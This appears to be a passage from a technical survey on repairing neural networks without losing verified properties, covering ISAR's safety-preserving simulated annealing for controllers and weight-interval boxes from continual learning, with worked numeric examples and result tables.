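None of these experiments tests repeated repair. Ma and colleagues increased the number of properties but repaired them all together from the same faulty network, rather than repairing one property, deploying the result, then repairing another and checking whether the first still held. The results support using ProRepair for a single joint repair, but they do not show how well its repairs hold after later ones.

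### Which inputs each guarantee covers

| Method | Protected after a successful repair |
|---|---|
| Goldberger and colleagues | Every point on the list |
| *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* | Every listed point, or every input in the encoded lines and slices |
| Majd and colleagues | Every sample in the repair set |
| REASSURE | The patched linear regions, with little change intended elsewhere |
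| Fu and colleagues | Every listed linear region, or the whole property after an exhaustive search |
| Ma and colleagues | Every input in the regions that the final verification covers |

Hard constraints prevent recorded counterexamples from returning, but they do not protect unrecorded conditions. The two-weight example shows this if we add a third input, c = (1, 0.75), whose score must be at most 0.4. At the starting weights the score is 0, so this condition holds and produces no counterexample. The joint solution (−1, 2) raises the score to 0.5 and violates the condition. Once we add the condition to the constraints, the solver returns (−1.4, 2.4), which satisfies all three.

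A retraining loop can avoid some of these failures by turning replayed samples into hard constraints on the weights. For property 3, the clear-of-conflict score must be higher than at least one other score. With a linear program, that other score has to be picked in advance, while a mixed-integer program can leave the choice to the solver.

That choice can make a solvable problem look impossible. Properties 2 and 3 always have a joint solution in the last layer if its constants can change. Setting all the layer's weights to zero and choosing constants that put the clear-of-conflict score between two other scores satisfies both properties for every input. This network would be useless because it always gives the same advice, but it shows that the properties are compatible. If a linear program finds no solution, the cause must be the advisories chosen for comparison or some other restriction.

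Whether a repair exists also depends on which layer is changed. Majd and colleagues found no last-layer repair for the rate limit or the banned combinations, but changing a hidden layer worked for both. With 752 photographs, *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* reports solutions in seven of the ten layers, proofs that two had none, and a timeout on the remaining one. An infeasible result therefore applies only to the weights that the solver was free to change.

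Repair also takes longer when the list is longer. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, trying all ten layers one after another took 15 minutes for 100 photographs and more than four hours for 752. Solving time can grow even faster in mixed-integer repair, because each new sample adds on-off choices. Majd and colleagues stopped a repair with 1,000 samples and 256 neurons per layer after ten hours and used the best solution found by then. It met every constraint, but the solver had not proved it was the best possible.

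The working-set procedure described earlier for training can reduce this computation. For a linear program, the final weight change is as small as if the solver had used the whole archive from the start. However, ordinary training does not enforce the constraints, so if it resumes afterwards, the next gradient step can violate any of them.

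## Blocking updates that would break a proved property

To continue ordinary training without losing a proved property, a training loop must check or correct each update before applying it. One approach tests every proposed update and discards any that would break the property. Another works out in advance which weight values preserve the property and adjusts any update that would leave that set so that the weights stay inside it.

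### Why rejecting bad updates can stop progress

The simplest method saves the current weights, applies an update, tests the protected properties, and restores the saved weights if any test fails. If the tests are reliable, no protected property can be lost, but the repair may stall.

In the earlier example with a = (1, 1) and b = (1, 0.5), the first correction leaves the score at a at its lower limit of 1 and the score at b 0.75 too high. The fastest way to lower the score at b also lowers the score at a, so the test rejects the step, however small it is. A training method that keeps proposing this direction will never find a step that passes. A change of (−0.1, 0.15) passes because it raises the score at a to 1.05 and lowers the score at b to 0.725. Only about one random direction in twenty has both effects.

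### Repair with Preservation

Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues present a repair algorithm built around a test for updates that would break a proved property in *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (2025). The article extends their conference paper, *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, which introduced the problem as Repair with Preservation.

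The networks they repair are controllers, and the requirement applies to everything that happens after a given starting state. A simulator runs the controller from that state and computes a margin for the whole trajectory, which is zero or above if the controller completes its task. Lu and colleagues divide the possible starting states into small regions. A verifier called Verisig then tries to prove that the controller succeeds from every state in each region. They also simulate 100 random starting states per region. This gives three groups:

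- proved regions, which the repair must protect;
- regions with at least one failed sample, which it tries to repair;
- regions with no proof and no failed sample, which it neither protects nor repairs.

The aim is to repair as many failed regions as possible while keeping every proved region proved. A method that changes nothing loses no proved regions, so the number of lost regions is informative only alongside the number repaired.

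### The barrier and the accept-or-reject test

The algorithm, Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair (ISAR), searches for weights that maximise a quantity called the energy:

e(θ) = average margin in the region under repair + λ × average log(margin) over the protected samples.

The second term is a logarithmic barrier. It falls slowly while a protected margin is large and steeply as the margin approaches zero. Halving a margin always lowers the term by the same amount, whether the margin goes from 2 to 1 or from 0.02 to 0.01. The logarithm of a negative number is undefined, so the algorithm uses a fixed value such as −1,000 for any protected sample that fails. The setting λ, which was 1 in the experiments, sets the weight of protection relative to repair.

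Simulated annealing is a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate, so that it can escape from a point where every small change looks bad. ISAR repeats these steps 100 times for the chosen region:

1. Add a small random number to every weight.
2. Compute the change in energy, Δe.
3. If Δe is zero or more, the candidate passes the first test. If Δe is negative, it passes with probability exp(Δe/τ).
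4. Compute the lowest margin among all protected samples. If it is negative, reject the candidate, whatever its energy.
5. Multiply τ, called the temperature, by 0.95.

Both versions of the paper print the probability in step 3 as exp(−Δe/τ). That sign is correct for a search that minimises energy, but ISAR maximises it, so the formula should be exp(Δe/τ). With Δe = −0.1 and τ = 1, the printed formula gives 1.105, which is not a probability. A program that copied it and treated anything above 1 as certain would accept every worse candidate that passed step 4. Under the correct formula, a candidate with Δe = −0.1 has a 90 per cent chance of passing step 3 in the first iteration, about 29 per cent in the fiftieth, and almost none in the hundredth.

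Step 4 is necessary because the barrier is only a penalty. In one case study, ISAR begins with 141 proved regions and therefore 14,100 protected samples. If one of them fails, the average in the barrier term drops by only about 0.07. A slightly larger improvement in the region under repair would outweigh that drop, but the test in step 4 does not allow this trade-off.

### A protected set that grows

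ISAR starts with the failed region whose samples have the highest average margin, since it is probably the easiest to repair. After each successful search, it simulates the samples in all the remaining failed regions again, because one repair often fixes others. It then adds every region whose 100 samples now pass to the protected set, which later repairs must preserve.

So a sample that has joined the protected set can't fail again within the same run, and the properties can't alternate as they did when the two conditions were repaired in turn. But each success makes the next repair harder, because the candidate has to pass more tests. The order of repair can affect the final result, and ISAR never undoes an early repair to make several later ones possible.

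### Results on two controllers

The first case study was an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. Its controller had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Lu and colleagues divided the starting positions and headings into 2,000 regions, each 0.1 metres by 1 degree.

The second was mountain car, a standard control problem in which a car must climb a hill within 110 seconds. The car's engine is too weak for it to climb directly, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The controller had two hidden layers of 16 neurons, and there were 900 regions.

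The table compares ISAR with the same search without the barrier and without the test in step 4. The times exclude verification.

| | Vehicle, ISAR | Vehicle, no safeguards | Mountain car, ISAR | Mountain car, no safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved regions before | 141 | 141 | 366 | 366 |
| Proved regions lost | 0 | 9 | 0 | 29 |
| Proved regions after | 173 | 132 | 469 | 485 |
| Failed regions before | 896 | 896 | 523 | 523 |
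| Failed regions repaired | 730 (81.4%) | 730 (81.4%) | 123 (23.5%) | 189 (36.1%) |
| Repair time | 1,560 s | 27 s | 360 s | 15 s |

Lu and colleagues in one place give ISAR's repair rate on mountain car as 23.9 per cent. The correct figure is 23.5 per cent (123 of 523 regions), which they give in their abstract and conclusion. A competing method repaired 23.9 per cent, which may explain the error.

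On the vehicle, protection did not reduce the number of repaired regions. On mountain car, it reduced the number by about a third. The unprotected search there ended with more proved regions in total, but that total does not show the 29 previously proved regions it lost.

The two sets of losses were probably of different kinds. On the vehicle, 166 regions had failed samples after the unprotected search, the same as the number of old failures it had left unrepaired. None of the nine lost regions therefore had a failed sample, so they lost their proofs without any known violation. On mountain car, 363 regions had failed samples, but only 334 of them were old failures. At most 11 of the other 29 had started with neither a proof nor a failure, so at least 18 of the lost regions contained real violations.

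The same arithmetic shows a weakness in ISAR. After its repair of mountain car, 400 of the old failed regions remained, but 410 regions had failed samples. ISAR lost no proved region, so the other ten must have got worse and must come from the group of 11 that it did not protect. Adding that group's samples to the protected set would have prevented this, but it might have blocked some repairs.

A region counts as repaired if all 100 of its samples pass, even without a proof. On the vehicle, the number of proved regions rose by 32, so at least 698 of the 730 repaired regions had no proof. On mountain car, at least 102 of the 123 repaired regions had one.

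### How the other repair methods compared

Several other methods lost far more of the proved regions on mountain car, where the controller has to learn a specific manoeuvre. Reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and error, repaired 23.9 or 27.3 per cent of the failed regions in its two best versions, slightly more than ISAR, but Lu and colleagues report that it lost 89.1 per cent of the proved regions. Two methods that imitate a safe controller lost 89.1 and 91.3 per cent of the proved regions and repaired less than 7 per cent of the failed ones. One was mixed-integer repair of a single layer, and the other tried to keep changes to the network as small as possible.

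The comparison puts the imitation methods at a disadvantage. They needed examples of successful trajectories, but the planner meant to produce them succeeded from only two of 8,173 failed starting states, which left 220 training points. On the vehicle, where they had 14,130 points, neither method lost a proved region, though both repaired fewer failed regions than ISAR.

The location of the losses supports the earlier explanation of regression. The proved regions that reinforcement learning broke on the vehicle were in the corner of the starting space farthest from the failures. Training had used only failed starting states, so the data did nothing to prevent changes elsewhere.

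One competing method left the weights unchanged but still broke some behaviour that had been correct. It used a shield, a program that overrides the controller when it predicts a failure. The shield's predictions were often wrong over long periods, and it caused failures from 4.9 per cent of the previously successful starting states on the vehicle and 41.8 per cent on mountain car.

Lu and colleagues also replaced ISAR's random search with gradient steps and kept the protection. This version repaired no regions on either system because, at each of three step sizes, every new set of weights made at least one protected sample fail. They attribute this to an energy function with many poor local optima. A retraining loop that adds a rejection test to ordinary gradient descent could also end up rejecting every update, so it needs another way to propose updates, such as gradient projection or random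 changes.

### Sampled protection and proof at the end

ISAR runs the verifier only before and after the repair, so during the repair it relies entirely on samples to protect proved properties. If 1 per cent of a region fails, 100 independent random samples will all miss the failure 37 per cent of the time. ISAR also draws its samples only once, so the search can find weights that satisfy the property at those points but violate it between them.

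The zeros in the table are therefore experimental results that the algorithm does not guarantee. Lu and colleagues recognise that a protected region might fail the final verification. They suggest taking more samples from it or increasing λ, but neither case study required this.

The sampled test would become a guarantee if the loop verified the protected regions after each successful search and restored the saved weights whenever the verifier could no longer prove one of them. Verification on the vehicle took an average of 360 seconds per region, so checking the 141 originally proved regions would take about 21 minutes on 40 processors, the number used in the conference paper. Repeating the check in each of the repair's seven rounds would add about two and a half hours. On mountain car, where each region took 1,975 seconds, one check of the 366 proved regions would take about five hours.

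The safeguards made the search 58 times slower for the vehicle and 24 times slower for mountain car, but added only about 26 minutes and 6 minutes, respectively. By comparison, verifying all the regions once on 40 processors takes about five hours for the vehicle and 12 hours for mountain car.

The amount of simulation grows quickly with the number of regions. Early in the vehicle's repair, a search of 100 iterations simulates 14,100 protected samples per iteration, or 1.4 million trajectories in total. By the end, there are 871 protected regions and a search simulates more than 8 million trajectories. Doubling the number of regions can double both the number of repairs and the simulation required for each one, so the total can grow fourfold.

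### A box of safe weights

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues avoid testing every update by computing a safe set of weights beforehand. This set is the certified region described earlier, which they call a locally invariant domain. Training can then use any data and any algorithm. After each step, a projection moves the weights to the nearest point in the set.

The most practical shape is a box, which gives each weight its own lower and upper limit. Projection then clamps the weights, moving any weight outside its limits to the nearer limit.

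Suppose the network computes θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, the weights are (1, 1), and the output at x = (1, 1) must be at least 1. The output is currently 2. If each weight can change by up to r, the lowest possible output is 2 − 2r, so r can be at most 0.5. With r = 0.5, the box allows both weights to range from 0.5 to 1.5, and every setting inside it keeps the output at 1 or more.

Now suppose training proposes (0.2, 1.8). Clamping changes this to (0.5, 1.5), although the proposal was safe, since all weights with θ₁ + θ₂ ≥ 1 are safe and 0.2 + 1.8 is still 2. The box covers only a small part of that safe area. A direct test of the output would have accepted the proposal unchanged, but clamping to the box keeps the weights safe without further tests, however many updates follow.

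A second requirement makes the box smaller. If θ₁ − θ₂ must also be at most 0.5, the worst case is θ₁ = 1 + r and θ₂ = 1 − r, which gives a difference of 2r, so the half-width r falls to 0.25. The same proposal, (0.2, 1.8), now becomes (0.75, 1.25), even though it satisfies both requirements.

A box can extend further in some directions than in others. The limits 0.2 ≤ θ₁ ≤ 1.3 and θ₂ ≥ 0.8 also guarantee both requirements, and they allow (1, 1) and (0.2, 1.8). How much a box restricts a repair therefore depends on how far it extends in each direction, as well as on its overall size.

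### Finding a large box in a neural network

The calculation passes intervals through the network's layers. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input is 2, their product lies between 1.8 and 2.2. Adding the lower limits together and the upper limits together gives an interval for each neuron, and the calculation then applies ReLU to both ends. At the last layer, each class has a lowest and a highest possible score. A classification is guaranteed throughout the box if the correct class's lowest score exceeds every other class's highest score. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, this takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network.

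The intervals are safe but often too wide. Suppose a neuron's value h lies between 0.9 and 1.1, two later neurons both copy it, and the output subtracts one copy from the other. The true output is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent and gives −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer, and intervals that start in an early layer pass through the most layers. The early layers may therefore end up almost frozen, leaving most of the room for change in the last layers.

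The method maximises the box's size subject to the requirement, using a Lagrange multiplier that it adjusts during the search. The search can stop at a box that slightly violates the requirement, so a separate calculation certifies the result.

A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the boxes that left the most room for learning a second task appeared early in the search, and that later enlargements mainly gave more room to weights with little influence on the output. Their program therefore saves several boxes, all of them safe, and training can use whichever is closest to the proposed weights or gives the lowest loss on the current data.

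They also tested whether a few examples of the next task could help them choose a box that left the weights room to change where that task needed it. On handwritten digits, average accuracy on the second task was 20 per cent with an ordinary box. Freezing some of the weights without using such examples raised it to about 39 per cent at best, and using them to choose which 82.5 per cent of the weights to freeze raised it to 73 per cent. The results varied widely between runs, but the idea suits repair well because a repair loop already has its next task, the new counterexamples, before it has to compute the box.

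### Combining boxes over several rounds

When several tasks need protection, the method intersects their boxes. For each weight, it takes the highest of the lower limits and the lowest of the upper limits. Every setting in the intersection meets all the requirements.

In the example, suppose the second requirement, θ₁ − θ₂ ≤ 0.5, needs protection only after the first box has moved the proposal to (0.5, 1.5). The difference is now −1, so a box around the new weights can have a half-width of 0.75. It runs from −0.25 to 1.25 for θ₁ and from 0.75 to 2.25 for θ₂. Its intersection with the first box runs from 0.5 to 1.25 for θ₁ and from 0.75 to 1.5 for θ₂. The current weights are at a corner of this intersection, so θ₁ can only rise and θ₂ can only fall. Both moves bring θ₁ − θ₂ closer to its limit of 0.5.

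Intersections can only shrink, so after many rounds there may be no room left for useful updates. If old data are still available, the method can compute a new box around the current weights that covers all the earlier tasks and may extend beyond the old intersection. In a repair loop, the equivalent is to stop, verify all the properties again and build a new box from the latest proved network.

### InterContiNet, the earlier method

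The idea of nested boxes comes from InterContiNet, a method presented in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022). It trains each task in two phases. First it trains the centre of the box by ordinary gradient descent, with a formula that keeps every weight inside the previous task's box. Then it shrinks the widest box that fits inside the old one until the guaranteed accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the accuracy at the centre. If the centre classifies 95.3 per cent of the first task correctly and the fraction is 95 per cent, accuracy on that task's training data cannot fall below about 90.5 per cent.

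Wołczyk and colleagues tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each split into five tasks with two classes per task. They used three settings. In the first, the network is given each image's task. In the second, it isn't, but every task uses the same two outputs. In the third, it must classify images among all ten classes. The table gives average accuracy over the five tasks at the end of training.

| Dataset and setting | Ordinary training | InterContiNet | Best other method without stored data | All tasks trained together |
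|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, task known | 96.3% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| MNIST, two shared outputs | 64.6% | 77.8% | 84.4% | 99.0% |
| MNIST, ten classes | 19.0% | 40.7% | 49.4% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, task known | 64.7% | 72.6% | 93.0% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10, two shared outputs | 69.2% | 69.5% | 77.0% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 15.6% | 19.1% | 17.4% | 82.7% |

The setting with two shared outputs most resembles repair, because the outputs keep their meaning while the inputs change. In that setting, InterContiNet clearly helped on MNIST but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10.

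The guarantees on CIFAR-10 were also very weak. The required fraction was only 10 per cent, compared with 80 or 90 per cent on MNIST. Even a network that classified every training image correctly would need a guaranteed accuracy of only 10 per cent, while guessing between two classes gives 50 per cent. Actual accuracy can stay well above the guarantee. In one test on images of clothing, Wołczyk and colleagues required only 5 per cent, and accuracy on the first task remained above 90 per cent throughout.

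InterContiNet cannot handle batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a layer's values using running averages, because later training changes those averages unpredictably. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also consider its optimisation numerically unstable, citing step sizes for shrinking the box that ranged from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰ across the experiments.

### Results with the newer boxes

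Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the same three settings. On split MNIST, they trained a small network with two convolutional layers and averaged the results over 100 runs. Their method was competitive with other methods that store no data, and its guarantees left more room for learning than InterContiNet's. With two shared outputs, it retained the first task better. With 15,000 stored old examples, it outperformed A-GEM in the ten-class setting, the hardest of the three.

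On split CIFAR10, they kept the image network ResNet18 fixed after the first task and computed boxes only for the classifier on top of it. With two shared outputs, their method was consistently more accurate than the alternatives, though its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy the alternatives achieved. All the methods did badly with ten classes. In their experiments with language models, they likewise computed boxes only for a final linear layer. These results are encouraging for repairs confined to the last layers, but they provide little evidence about protecting every weight in a deep network.

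Training on two MNIST tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to compute the box, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training and 70 for InterContiNet.

### The guarantee covers an average

The published boxes guarantee only average performance, not that a property holds over a whole region. Suppose a box guarantees 99 per cent accuracy on 10,000 examples. A network with weights in that box may still misclassify 100 of them, and these could all come from the region of one safety property. More likely, none of the examples comes from that region, because such regions can be tiny, as with property 3 in ACAS Xu.

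The correction for sample size does not solve this, because even a true average of 99.99 per cent allows violations. InterContiNet does not apply this correction, so its guarantee covers only the training examples.

*SafeAdapt* uses the same approach for controllers. It collects demonstrations of safe behaviour on the original task, computes the largest box it can from them, and clamps every weight to that box after each update on the new task. The protected property concerns safety more directly than classification accuracy does, but the box still depends on which situations the demonstrations include.

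With a small change, these boxes would be immediately useful in a repair loop. The loop can require the lowest possible margin at every stored counterexample to be zero or above, instead of bounding the average over a sample. This avoids sampling error because the requirement concerns exactly those points. No update inside the box could then bring back a stored counterexample. As with a full archive, the inputs between the points would remain unprotected.

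### What a box for a whole property would need

*Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) already contains the right definition. It calls a set of weights safe if every setting in it gives an allowed output for every input in a region. In the notation used here, a box T protects a property when

N(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X and every θ ∈ T.

That paper uses such sets to calculate how likely a network with random weights is to be safe. The same sets could limit the updates made during repair.

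The calculation has to cover the inputs and the weights together. In the example with a required output of at least 1, suppose the property covers every x with both coordinates between 0.9 and 1.1, instead of only the point (1, 1). The lowest possible output is 2 × 0.9 × (1 − r), so the half-width falls from 0.5 to about 0.44. If the coordinates can be as low as 0.5, the current weights still satisfy the property, but the half-width is zero, so the box allows no change to them.

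Repair therefore has to leave some margin before the box is computed. If the weights in the single-point example gave an output of 1.0001, the half-width would be only 0.00005. A repair that stops at a margin of 0.0001, as many do, leaves almost no room for the next round to change the weights.

In a deep network, intervals computed once for the whole input region would usually be too wide to prove the property. The program would have to split the region, as verifiers do, and prove the property on each part for the entire box of weights. Splitting the weights too is impractical when there are thousands of them. As with training on whole regions, splitting the inputs is more realistic for ACAS Xu than for images, especially if only the last layer can change.

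Every property, including those that have never failed, also needs its own proof over the final box. Pham and Sun use certificate clipping to restore neurons to their proved ranges. This method already works with whole input regions, but it acts after training and can fail. A box proved for the whole region would make that correction unnecessary, as long as clamping is the last operation on the weights.
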